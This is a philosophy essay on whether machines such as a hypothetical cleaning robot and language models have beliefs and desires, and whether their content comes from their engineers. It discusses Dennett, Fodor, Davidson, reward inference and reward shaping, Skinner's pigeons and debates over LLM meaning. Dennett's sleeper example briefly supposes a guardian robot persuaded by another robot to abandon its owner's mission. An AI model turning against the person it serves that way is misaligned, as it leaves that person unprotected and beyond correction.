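We can't tell from the inside of the machine whether it makes a mistake when it first accepts a quarter-balboa. Dennett thinks that depends on whether somebody selected the machine for its new job. If the Panamanian owners chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though it may become a quarter-balboa detector later, as people get into the habit of relying on it, even if they form no intention about it. The original designers may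 never hear of the new use, and their intentions then "count for nothing".

Believers in original intentionality can accept all this, because they think a drinks machine has none. Dennett's next example is a frog. Its eye responds to small, dark, moving spots, and its tongue shoots out at them. Suppose scientists rescue the last few frogs of a species and keep them in a zoo without flies, where keepers launch food pellets past them. The frogs that detect pellets best leave the most offspring, and eventually the zoo has many frogs that have never seen a fly. Dennett thinks their eyes now signal pellets, and that it would be a mistake to ask exactly when the change happened.

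Dennett treats people in the same way. In an example from the original essay, a tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, and that gas has always been methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. They know no chemistry, so nothing they have done or would do favours either meaning. Dennett concludes that there is no deeper fact about which meaning they had in mind.

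### A robot to guard a sleeper

Suppose a woman wants to see the year 2401. She will have to spend about four centuries unconscious in a refrigerated capsule, which needs power and protection. She could put it in a fixed building, but somebody might want to build a motorway there. So she has the capsule built into a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger.

Since she can't give it orders, the robot must make its own plans. Other sleepers have robots too, all competing for energy, and hers must decide quickly which robots to trust. It will set itself goals she could not have predicted, some of which may take a century to achieve. Another robot might persuade it to give up protecting her and adopt another mission.

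Anyone who thinks that machines have only derived intentionality must say that whatever this robot's states mean, they get their meaning from the sleeper, even when the robot is working against her. Dennett calls this view client centrism. He replies that the sleeper is in the same position as her robot. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he describes living bodies as survival machines for genes. His argument is roughly this:

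1. If a robot's intentionality is only derived because the robot was built to serve something else, the same is true of anything built to serve something else.
2. Natural selection built people to preserve their genes.
3. Therefore, either people have only derived intentionality, or being built to serve something else does not stop a thing from having intentionality of its own.

Dennett calls our intentionality both derived and real. He rejects the idea of a further, absolute kind that people have and robots can't have.

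If Dennett's argument works, the fact that the cleaning robot's purposes came from engineers no longer counts against its having beliefs. But the argument doesn't support the designer account, on which the engineers' desires determine what the robot believes. If the sleeper woke and found her robot working for a rival, she could not work out what it believed by consulting her own wishes. On Dennett's view, its states would mean whatever made best sense of its dealings with the world.

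The cleaning robot is also much simpler than the sleeper's robot. Dennett thinks a machine gains real intentionality by degrees, as it gets better at controlling and protecting itself. Dretske partly disagreed, telling Dennett that an artifact might acquire original intentionality but could not have it at the moment of its creation. Dennett agreed with some of this, but again asked why design couldn't do what learning does.

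### Is natural selection like an engineer?

Bence Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, doubts that natural selection is enough like a programmer for Dennett's argument to work. He points out that a feature isn't derived just because something outside helps to explain it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. A programmer's design, by contrast, is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do, and Dennett needs natural selection to do the same for the mind.

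Some philosophers of biology doubt that selection explains an individual's traits at all. Suppose a mutation gives one animal a useful trait that her brother lacks. He dies young, and she passes the trait on to her daughter. Elliott Sober argues that the mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has it, and that her uncle's death is irrelevant. Karen Neander replies that selection helps explain such traits when its effects build up over many generations. Nanay does not rest his case on this dispute, and he grants that Dennett could avoid part of it by talking about why a trait is common in a population.

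His main objection is about what makes two things the same type. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or corkscrews of its type, to open them. But natural selection acted on the hearts of a man's ancestors, so it gives his own heart a function only if his heart is of the same type as theirs. Nanay considers three ways to define the type:

- Hearts might be the things with the function of pumping blood. This is circular, because the function is what we are trying to explain.
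- They might be things with a certain shape and structure, but a malformed heart is still a heart.
- They might be things that develop from copies of the same genes. By that test, an eagle's wing would be the same type of thing as an ancient amphibian's foreleg. We could count only recent ancestors, but how recent they must be depends on when selection began to favour the limb for something new, which brings back function.

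Nanay concludes that computers have derived intentionality in a sense that people don't. He adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

Even if he is right, his contrast fits a hand-written program much better than it fits X. Nobody designed X, so no programmer's design is enough to explain what X is supposed to do. We also don't have to compare X with its ancestors, because training changed the same network that drives the robot. The problem about types therefore doesn't arise until a factory copies that network.

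Jerry Fodor, whose 1985 remark that Searle was right about robots partly led Dennett to write the essay, had a different objection. He made fun of the idea that organisms are artifacts, saying of teddy bears and real bears that "we stuff the one and Mother Nature stuffs the other." *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* (Fodor 1996) argues that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything Dennett's account offers. A later essay, quoted in the blog post *Another historian criticises FAPP*, gives a reason for doubting the comparison with design. Breeders have minds, so there is a fact about which traits they breed for and we can ask them, whereas natural selection has no mind to ask.

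In *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*, Harnad quotes Fodor as saying that Darwin committed a "fallacy of subtraction" if he modelled natural selection on breeding with the breeder taken away. Harnad replies that nothing is missing, because the environment determines which animals reproduce in the wild, as a breeder does on a farm, but without deciding anything.

Harnad is right about how traits spread, but Fodor's question is about what they are selected *for*. Suppose a woman breeds from her friendliest dogs, and their puppies also have floppy ears. She was breeding for friendliness, not floppy ears. Without a breeder, we need another way to say which trait was selected for, such as asking what would have happened if dogs had one trait without the other. The same method showed that X was not about beetle larvae, but it could not settle whether X was about dust on the floor or weight at the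 sensor. Dennett is happy to leave some such questions open, whereas Fodor thinks an account of what minds mean must settle them.

If natural selection has no purposes, it has no intentionality for people to inherit, so theirs would be original even though evolution produced them. That is a simple way to resist Dennett, but it doesn't show that a machine's content must come from its makers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes Fodor's own theory of content as relying on causes. A painted mule can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras cause such thoughts. Likewise, one could ask whether speckled tiles activate X only because dust does, without asking who built the robot or why.

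In *Postscript, 1994*, a short addition to a reprint of his essay, Dennett (1994) says he was astonished that philosophers dismissed the essay as too radical. He says the biology behind it is uncontested. Human bodies, like those of all other creatures, come from a design process that tracks the "interests" of genes, and people disagree only about how important this is. He has a point about the biology, but Fodor and Nanay could accept it and still deny that it makes people's thoughts derived. To show that it does, Dennett needs a further claim about how meaning depends on selection, and the postscript does not argue for one.

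### Assigning beliefs and desires together

Dennett's view of belief doesn't depend entirely on the comparison with engineers. He is an interpretivist, which means he thinks that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. We interpret a chess computer this way when we predict that it will move its queen because it wants to win and sees that the queen is in danger. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance.

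Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed other versions in papers both called "Radical Interpretation", published in 1973 and 1974 respectively. Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what he believes. She can't work out either one first, because if he points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", the word might mean "rabbit", or it might mean "hare" and he might be mistaken. So she assigns meanings and beliefs together, in the way that makes him consistent and, in her view, mostly right. Davidson later added desires, building on Ramsey's method for measuring a person's beliefs and desires together from his choices.

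Lewis imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and asks what these facts determine about his mind. On Lewis's view, Karl has the beliefs and desires that best satisfy several principles at once. He should believe what someone with his evidence ought to believe, and want what someone with his life could reasonably want. His beliefs and desires should also give him good reasons for what he does.

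*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes a similar statement by Robert Stalnaker, who calls belief and desire "correlative dispositional states". Like Whyte, he defines each by the other, but this circularity is harmless for an interpretivist, who can work out beliefs and desires together. Someone solving a crossword works out the across and down answers together in the same way, and the answers are right if they fit the clues and one another.

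More than one combination of beliefs and desires can explain the same behaviour. When a woman leaves home with an umbrella, we assume that she wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will keep the rain off. Her behaviour would fit equally well if she wanted to get soaked and believed that umbrellas attract rain. Davidson and Lewis would reject the second interpretation on a principle they call charity, because it gives her a belief that nothing in her experience supports. But there are a great many such alternatives, and charity has to exclude nearly all of them.

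### One robot, several minds

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out the difficulty mathematically. They describe an agent by a reward R, which stands for what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. A perfectly rational planner would choose the policy that earns the most reward, while other planners make mistakes. An observer who knows only the agent's policy, π, has to find a pair for which

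p(R) = π

Now let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If the robot behaves as though it wants R and pursues it well, it also behaves as though it wants the exact opposite and pursues that as badly as possible. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation can tell them apart.

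Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring what people want, but the same reasoning raises a problem for the content of X. Suppose X sends the robot to a patch 10 metres away. With the usual reward, driving there is better than staying put if more than 1 gram reaches the sensor. If we reverse the reward, driving is better if less than 1 gram does. The table adds two more pairs of reward and content that fit the same behaviour.

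| What the robot wants | How it chooses | What X represents |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the sensor, without too much driving | It picks the best action | More than 1 gram will reach the sensor |
| The exact opposite | It picks the worst action | Less than 1 gram will reach the sensor |
| To do whatever its policy tells it to do | It picks the best action | Nothing that could be false, since driving always succeeds |
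| Nothing | It follows its policy regardless | Nothing, since no action succeeds or fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest pair that fits the robot's behaviour doesn't help. Once we have described the policy, we need only a few more words to say that the robot wants to follow it, or that it wants nothing and follows it anyway. Any other pair that fits must contain enough information to work out the policy, so it can't be much simpler than these. They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about an agent's values or rationality that its behaviour alone can't supply.

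Davidson and Lewis could reply that charity is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the pair that makes the robot act against its own wishes on every trip. But it doesn't so easily rule out the pair on which the robot wants only to follow its policy, because that pair makes the robot perfectly rational and completely successful. To exclude it, we have to say that wanting only this is unreasonable. When we interpret other people, we can use our own wants as a guide to what is reasonable. It is less clear what a cleaning robot ought to want, so it is tempting to ask its engineers.

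Even if we assume that the robot chooses well, different rewards can lead to the same best policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let Φ be a rule that assigns a number to every state. Each time the robot moves from state s to state s′, we add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Over a course of action that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

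[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the one in the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. If Φ is 0 at the end of the trip, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term is the same whatever the robot does from s₀, so the best choice doesn't change. Engineers use this method, called reward shaping, to help a system learn faster by rewarding it for getting closer to a goal.

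The robot in the corridor can suck up a crumb for a reward of 1, or enter the bedroom for −1 and then drive to 5 grams of dust for 4. With γ at 0.9, the bedroom trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. Suppose we set Φ to 5 in the bedroom and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Suck up the crumb | 1 | 1 |
| Enter the bedroom | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 |
| Drive from the bedroom to the dust | 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
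| Whole bedroom trip, discounted | 2.6 | 3.5 − 0.9 = 2.6 |

With the original reward, the robot seems to put up with the drive to the bedroom for the sake of the dust. With the shaped reward, it seems to enjoy entering the bedroom and to find collecting the dust a chore, but both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

Shaping affects X's content less than reversing the reward does. The shaped robot loses 0.5 for every step it spends doing nothing in the bedroom, which adds up to −5 if it stays there forever. Driving to a patch with *g* grams gives *g* − 1 − 5, which is still better than staying put when *g* is more than 1. X keeps the same content as long as we judge driving by that comparison. If we instead counted the drive as a success only when its own reward was positive, X would mean that there were more than 6 grams.

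### What can the engineers settle?

If many interpretations fit the robot, the engineers' intentions might be evidence for one of them, or they might be part of what makes that interpretation correct. A baseball spectator who saw the ball reach first base before the runner has evidence that the runner should be out, but the umpire's call is what puts him out.

In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) thinks that makers have little more authority than anyone else over what their artifacts mean. He recalls umpiring at first base and jerking up his thumb, the signal for "out", while shouting "Safe!" When people asked which he had meant, he couldn't say. He finally decided that the shout should count because he was better at speaking than at signalling, but anyone else could have reached the same verdict for the same reason.

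Dennett says in the same essay that an inventor is "just another user" of the thing she invents. She may set out to make an alarm clock and make only a paperweight. When a robot does something ambiguous, we can first ask what would have been sensible for it to do. If that doesn't help, we can ask the designers, but the robot may have changed in ways they didn't foresee. Dennett calls their opinions "valuable evidence" that may still not settle the matter.

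The cleaning robot's engineers can give us evidence that the code rewards weight at the sensor and that training strengthens whatever brings more reward. This is a good reason not to interpret the robot as hating dust and choosing badly. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, explains why such knowledge matters. If we could see only a small part of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it looked like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if we thought somebody had drawn a map. In the same way, Millikan argues, a few sensible actions give us reason to expect more only if we think something designed the creature to act sensibly.

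The engineers' testimony is good evidence because we can learn from it how the robot came to behave as it does. A complete record of the training would be equally good evidence. If the engineers died and the records burned, we would know less about what the robot believes, but its beliefs would be the same. The interpretation that best predicts the robot's behavior may differ from what its engineers meant, as it did in the litter tray case.

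Engineers' intentions might also decide between two interpretations that fit the robot's behaviour equally well. When the robot drives to damp dust and picks nothing up, X is true if it represents dirt on the floor and false if it represents dirt that will pass the sensor. An interpretivist should look for more behaviour before asking the engineers. If the robot kept going over the same damp patch, it would be easier to interpret as believing there was dirt there and failing to lift it. If it left at once and avoided damp patches from then on, the other interpretation would fit better.

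If the behaviour fits both contents equally well, Millikan and Dennett would disagree about what to do next. Millikan thinks we should ask what selection or learning favoured in the past. We may not be able to find out, but "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." Here, though, even a perfect record wouldn't help, because both contents were true of every patch in training. Dennett thinks there is no fact of the matter when more than one such interpretation has good support. We could agree to follow the engineers' wishes, but this would only be a convention, as when a club agrees to settle ties by age.

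An interpretivist could instead count the engineers' purposes among the facts that an interpretation has to fit. Davidson counted history among those facts. He held that an exact duplicate of him, created by a lightning strike in a swamp, would have no thoughts because it would have no past. Dennett also counts purposes when he says that the drinks machine is correct on its first day in Panama if the new owners selected it to accept quarter-balboas. By the same reasoning, the two robots that drove over the sugar might differ, because one team wanted clean floors and the other wanted dust.

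But Dennett treats the sleeper's robot differently. The more independently it acts, the less we can learn from its owner's purposes about what its states mean. This is awkward for the designer account. In his examples, the owners' purposes settle most about a machine too simple to have beliefs, except in a manner of speaking, and least about the robot that most plausibly has them. The cleaning robot, which has one job and makes few plans, is more like the drinks machine. If the engineers' purposes do settle what X represents, that may be a sign that X is not much of a belief.

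### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether the models have these.

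Some of the evidence comes from games such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. GPT-3 made more generous proposals after playing the responder, and GPT-4 asked for less as the responder after playing the proposer. More recent systems write and test software over many steps, dividing a large task into smaller ones and changing their plans when something fails. An interpretivist would naturally say that such a system believes the program has a fault and wants to fix it.

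Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. These agents usually begin each session with no memory of the last one, and a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. A defender of machine beliefs could say that every session creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that the varied behaviour all serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Another complication is that the agents' goals come from users' prompts, which makes the desires we attribute to them "parasitic on explicit instructions".

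If Dennett is right, that last complication is the least serious. When a manager asks her assistant to book a hotel room, he can come to want to book it, even though the goal came from her. Whether he does depends on how he pursues the goal, such as whether he tries another hotel if the first is full and stops looking once he has a room. We have more reason to attribute a desire to an agent that keeps to its goal in these ways than to one that loses track of it whenever somebody rephrases the request.

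Goldstein and Levinstein suspect that it will be easier to show that language models have beliefs and desires if these depend on internal representations, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026) disagree with this approach in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* because they doubt that current methods of looking inside a model can tell a belief from a similar state, though they do not deny that models have beliefs. For example, a barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says in court, but it depends on her role there, whereas a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another. A researcher who found the state that guided her speeches wouldn't yet know whether it was acceptance or belief.

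The methods may also find the wrong property. Researchers often train a second, smaller network to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. But true sentences are often ones that experts widely believe, and the smaller network might be detecting expert agreement instead. Friedman and Duede propose testing how a model behaves in many settings while varying its evidence and what is at stake.

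Such tests could show that a model only accepts something, or that it changes its mind for bad reasons. They could not exclude a reversed interpretation, because that agrees with the ordinary one in every setting. Looking inside the model might not exclude it either. Suppose researchers found that the cleaning robot stores a number for each patch, that the number rises with the amount of dust, and that the robot drives to the patch with the highest number. This would show that the robot wants dust only if the number measures how good a patch is rather than how bad. Researchers need charity to decide which it measures, whether they start from behaviour or from the network.

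## Is a state whose content comes from engineers a belief?

A car's fuel gauge gets its content from people, and it can be wrong, as when the needle sticks at "full" while the tank empties. Yet few people would say that the gauge believes anything. If the engineers' desires make the cleaning robot's state X about dirt, then X can also be true or false, but that isn't enough to make it a belief.

X makes the robot move, whereas the gauge's needle has no effect unless a driver looks at it, but this difference is small. The float in a toilet cistern shuts off the water when it rises high enough, and few people apart from McCarthy, who allowed that thermostats have beliefs, would say that the float believes the cistern is full.

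How someone acts on a belief also depends on what she wants. A woman who believes there is a cake in the kitchen will go there if she is hungry and keep away if she is on a diet. X always sends the robot to the patch, perhaps because the robot has nothing that corresponds to hunger or a diet.

### A desire outside the machine

The designer account takes the standard of success from the engineers' desire but leaves the causing of action to the network. This invites an objection:

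1. According to success semantics, a state is a belief only if it works together with a desire to cause behaviour.
2. The engineers' desire is not in the robot and does not work together with X to move it.
3. If something inside the robot does play that part, it can also set the standard of success, so the engineers' desire is not needed.
4. If nothing inside the robot plays that part, X is not a belief.
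5. Therefore, either X doesn't need the engineers' desire for its content, or X is not a belief.

A defender might dispute the second step, because the engineers' desire did lead to the reward, the training and eventually the driving. But that desire doesn't control the driving as it happens. A thirsty woman who stops wanting water as she reaches for a flask will normally put her hand down, whereas the robot will still set off for the next patch if the engineers stop caring about floors.

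The third step is easier to resist, because the state that moves the robot need not have content of its own. Suppose the robot has two modes. In cleaning mode, X makes it drive to the patch. In docking mode, as it returns to the charger, X makes it steer round the patch to keep its wheels clean. X now combines with two different inner states, rather as the belief about the cake combines with hunger or a diet. A defender can say that cleaning mode moves the robot and that the engineers' desire determines the purpose of the movement.

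This is probably the best reply available, but it changes the designer account. The engineers' desire now gives content to something in the robot that already functions as a desire, instead of replacing a desire the robot lacks. The original robot may have no such thing. We would also need a reason to think that cleaning mode is directed at what the engineers want and not at whatever training strengthened.

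One could try to avoid the fourth step by going back to Ramsey, who spoke of usefulness and not of desires, but it matters whom the behaviour is useful to. Ramsey's chicken believes that the caterpillars are poisonous because leaving them alone is useful if they are. Driving to the patch is likewise useful to the engineers if there is dirt there. But suppose the chicken avoids some bitter but harmless caterpillars, and the farmer collects the rare moths they turn into. Leaving them alone is useful to the farmer if they are the rare kind, yet nobody would say that the chicken believes they are rare.

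### Experts and twin planets

People's thoughts depend on things outside them too. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagines a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate on the other planet. Oscar uses "water" to refer to H₂O and his duplicate uses it to refer to XYZ, although nothing in their minds distinguishes the two men.

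Other people can also affect what a speaker's words refer to. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because others in his community can tell them apart. He calls this a division of linguistic labour.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues for a similar conclusion about thoughts. His example is a patient who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh and also has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that his is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. Burge argues that if doctors used the word for a wider range of ailments, the same man would have no beliefs about arthritis, because no one would have a word that could have given him the idea of it. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, denies that the case supports a general conclusion about what people's attitudes depend on.

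On the designer account, engineers must supply a desire to the two identical robots that drove over the sugar. This is more than doctors do when they affect what a patient believes without changing anything inside him, because they only affect what an existing attitude is about. Burge does think that desires depend on a person's surroundings, and he lists them along with beliefs in an interview, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014), *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*. When Oscar is thirsty, he wants H₂O, and his duplicate wants XYZ. But both are already thirsty, and the chemistry of the lakes only determines what each wants to drink.

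The same goes for experts. If Putnam orders an elm for his garden, botanists' use of the word helps determine which tree he has asked for, but if he doesn't want a tree, a botanist's love of elms doesn't give him that desire.

The externalist reply is therefore stronger for the robot with two modes, which has an inner state that pushes it towards patches, than for the original robot. But the engineers must still stand in the right relation to that state. In the interview, Burge mentions causal relations to the physical environment, including those in a creature's learning history, and communication with people we rely on to connect us to the world. The robot has the first kind of relation to dust. If it had trained on a different powder that looked and weighed the same, X would plausibly be about that powder. But this depends on what was on the floor, whatever the engineers wanted. The robot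 lacks the second kind of relation because it can't take in anything its engineers say.

### Pigeons in a missile

Animal trainers often want something different from what their animals want. In *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960), the psychologist B. F. Skinner describes an extreme case from the Second World War, when he and his colleagues trained pigeons to steer a missile called the Pelican.

A lens in the missile's nose would project an image of the ground onto a translucent plate. A pigeon in a harness pecked at the image of the target, and in training it occasionally received a few grains of food. As long as the target was in the centre of the plate, the pecks did not change the steering. If the image moved even a quarter of an inch, the pecks let more air through the valves on one side, which sent a correction to the controls. The design had room for three pigeons, and the steering would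 follow the majority.

The pigeons were very good at tracking a target. One held a simulated missile on a particular street crossing in an aerial map for five minutes. A committee of leading scientists watched another peck steadily at its target but could hardly keep from laughing, and the government soon ended the project.

The trainers wanted to hit the enemy, and the pigeons wanted grain. Suppose a pigeon had flown in a real missile and pecked at the image of an enemy ship. If the trainers' desire determined the content of the state that made it peck, the state would represent roughly that an enemy ship was in that direction. If the pigeon's own desire determined the content, the state would represent that pecking there would sooner or later bring grain. On the flight, the first content would be true and the second false, since no grain would ever come. In the training box, where the image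 came from a picture, the first would be false and the second true.

A story Skinner repeats about the First World War separates the two desires even more clearly. The British navy is said to have sent its own submarines through the English Channel, releasing food, until gulls learned to follow any submarine they saw. People on shore could then watch for flocks of gulls. The navy wanted the gulls to find German submarines, but only British ones fed them. Following a German submarine was therefore a success by the navy's standard and a failure by the gull's, and following a British one was the reverse. If a gull had any belief about the submarine it was following, it was surely that the submarine would provide food.

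We use the animals' desires because those desires drive their behavior. Skinner's team worked out how hungry the pigeons should be for the best results, and a well-fed pigeon might presumably see the same image and leave it alone. The trainers' desire had no such effect on the birds. Skinner kept 30 of them after the project ended, and tests showed that a pigeon would strike its target at once even after six years without practice, long after the plan to use them in the Pelican had been abandoned.

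Suppose we replace the pigeon with a network that learns from the same images and gets a reward of 1 for each touch near the centre of the target. The network isn't hungry, so no desire for food competes with the trainers' desire. But the trainers' desire is no more closely connected to the network's states than it was to the pigeon's. Unless something else in the network plays the role that hunger played in the pigeon, the network's state seems to indicate the target and steer the missile in the way the signal in a radar homing device does.

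### What could take the place of hunger?

The reward function is an obvious candidate. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that even model-free agents can act with intent. These agents learn by trial and error, without learning to predict what their actions will lead to. Ashton and Franklin hold that they have aims or desires "because they necessarily have a reward function".

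Ashton and Franklin consider a definition of intent from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They suggest that an agent could be said to want an outcome if it gets a reward for it. Training has made the agent more likely to do what led to the outcome in the past, and this might count as acting on a belief. They concede that this may stretch the idea of belief too far, because a model-free agent cannot predict what its action will bring about.

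The desire is also a problem, because once training ends, the reward function cannot move the agent any more than the engineers' desire can. Ashton and Franklin partly allow for this when they conclude that we may be able to ascribe intent to such an agent only if we consider it together with its training environment. This is closer to the view that training fixes content than to the designer account, because the training environment includes the engineers' code but not what they meant by it.

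Ashton and Franklin also propose a test based on disappointment. Duff suggested that a person intends the effects without which she would consider her action a failure. An agent that estimates the value of its actions has something like an expectation, and the result can fall short of it.

Suppose the cleaning robot is still learning, and its estimate for driving to a certain patch is 4. The patch turns out to be a clean tile 10 metres away, so the reward is −1, 5 less than the estimate. If the patch is instead the tray of clean cat litter, the reward is 39.5, 35.5 more than the estimate. The litter result disappoints the engineers, even though it exceeds the robot's estimate. If the test reveals an aim, it is the one in the written reward. Once the engineers switch off learning, the robot stops comparing results with estimates, and it is doubtful that the test reveals even that aim.

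A stored goal is a more promising replacement for hunger. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) asks whether a machine can be an agent in its own right or only extends its designer's agency. He is replying to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued in 1981 that machines can't act. She held that an agent must be able to form intentions, that this requires thinking "I shall do this" from a first-person perspective, and that no program can produce such a perspective.

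Berkich thinks this asks too much even of people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds. Berkich prefers Davidson's account, on which someone does one thing with the intention of doing another if she favours the second, believes the first will achieve it, and acts because of these attitudes.

The attitudes must also cause the action in the right way. Suppose a man who wants to get to England boards a plane marked "London". The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. The man's attitudes helped get him where he wanted to go, but only by luck.

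Baker also assumed that a machine has only the information its programmer gives it. Berkich compares such a machine to a toy car that follows a route set by the notches in a plastic disk. He replies that a learning machine is more like a car that cuts new notches when it meets obstacles. His example is the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity*. Mission control told them where to go, but they mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and he grants that further argument is needed to show that a computer can have attitudes such as beliefs.

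Davidson's account still requires the agent to be in favour of something, and the rover's stored destination is a reasonable candidate. If mission control changed the destination, the same map of the rocks would lead the rover along a different route. The map therefore works with the destination much as a belief works with a desire. Although mission control supplied the destination, we don't need to know what anyone there wants once the rover has stored it. The rover's map would be just as accurate if the controller who sent the coordinates hoped the rover would get stuck. The simple cleaning robot has cut its own notches, but it may have no destination.

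### Can deference stand in for an intention?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a chatbot can't borrow even the meanings of its words from people, although learning from what people wrote might seem to make it better placed than a robot to borrow content. They argue that a chatbot's words have literal meaning only if it has the right kinds of intentions, and that it has no such intentions.

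To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most of us would still call her statement false. If so, what she said depends on which kind of bat she meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand her differently. They argue that the point holds for all words, since any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. For Sita to have the required intention, it is enough that her idea of the animal explains why she used the word. The intention need not be conscious or elaborate.

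Their case for the second premise relies on how language models process text. A program first splits the text into short strings of characters, which often don't match the units that carry meaning, and turns each string into a list of numbers. "Bat" gets the same numbers whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment. But this is true only of the model's starting numbers. Later layers adjust them to fit the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This doesn't show that the model intends anything, but it weakens this part of their case.

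Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, used Putnam's kind of externalism to defend chatbots. In an example adapted from their work, Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, but her claim is still about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from people who use them to refer to things, so perhaps its words refer to the same things.

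Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy defers to others when she uses the name, and that deferring requires an intention. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she heard it from. If Kripke heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam likewise required an intention to refer to the same stuff as other speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a very slight intention of this sort may be necessary, but see no clear argument that language models can't have one.

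Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that people can learn so much from chatbots' outputs, even if those outputs have no meaning, because readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would if an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning.

Others deny that each use of a word needs an intention behind it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* draws on theories by Gareth Evans and Millikan, which explain a word's meaning by how a community uses it or by how the word has been reproduced over time. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine a doctor who means to text his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but sends the message to a nurse. If the nurse then runs a medical test at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions,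 though he didn't intend to ask her for a test.

Stone and Stojnić, unlike Wheeler, do not rely on the designers' intentions to explain what a chatbot's words mean. If a weather service's program turns figures into sentences by rules its engineers wrote, its output can get its meaning from their intentions. But a chatbot's engineers do not decide what each of its sentences should convey.

Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, a chatbot's meaningful sentences need not express beliefs. They explicitly leave open whether a chatbot that produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain" itself means anything by the sentence. Meaningless output would not show that a machine had no beliefs either, since dogs presumably have beliefs without having words.

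Kripke's point about deference still matters for the designer account, because X does not defer to anyone, though a more advanced robot might. Suppose its owner tells it in English that clean cat litter isn't dirt. From then on, it leaves the litter tray alone, and when it finds sand spilled from a child's sandpit, it asks her whether that counts as dirt. It now treats her use of "dirt" as a standard for its own classifications, much as Burge's patient treats his doctor's use of "arthritis". What she means by the word could then help determine what the robot's states are about, including in cases that neither of them has thought of. But the robot would still need something of its own, such as a stored goal, to make it seek out dirt.
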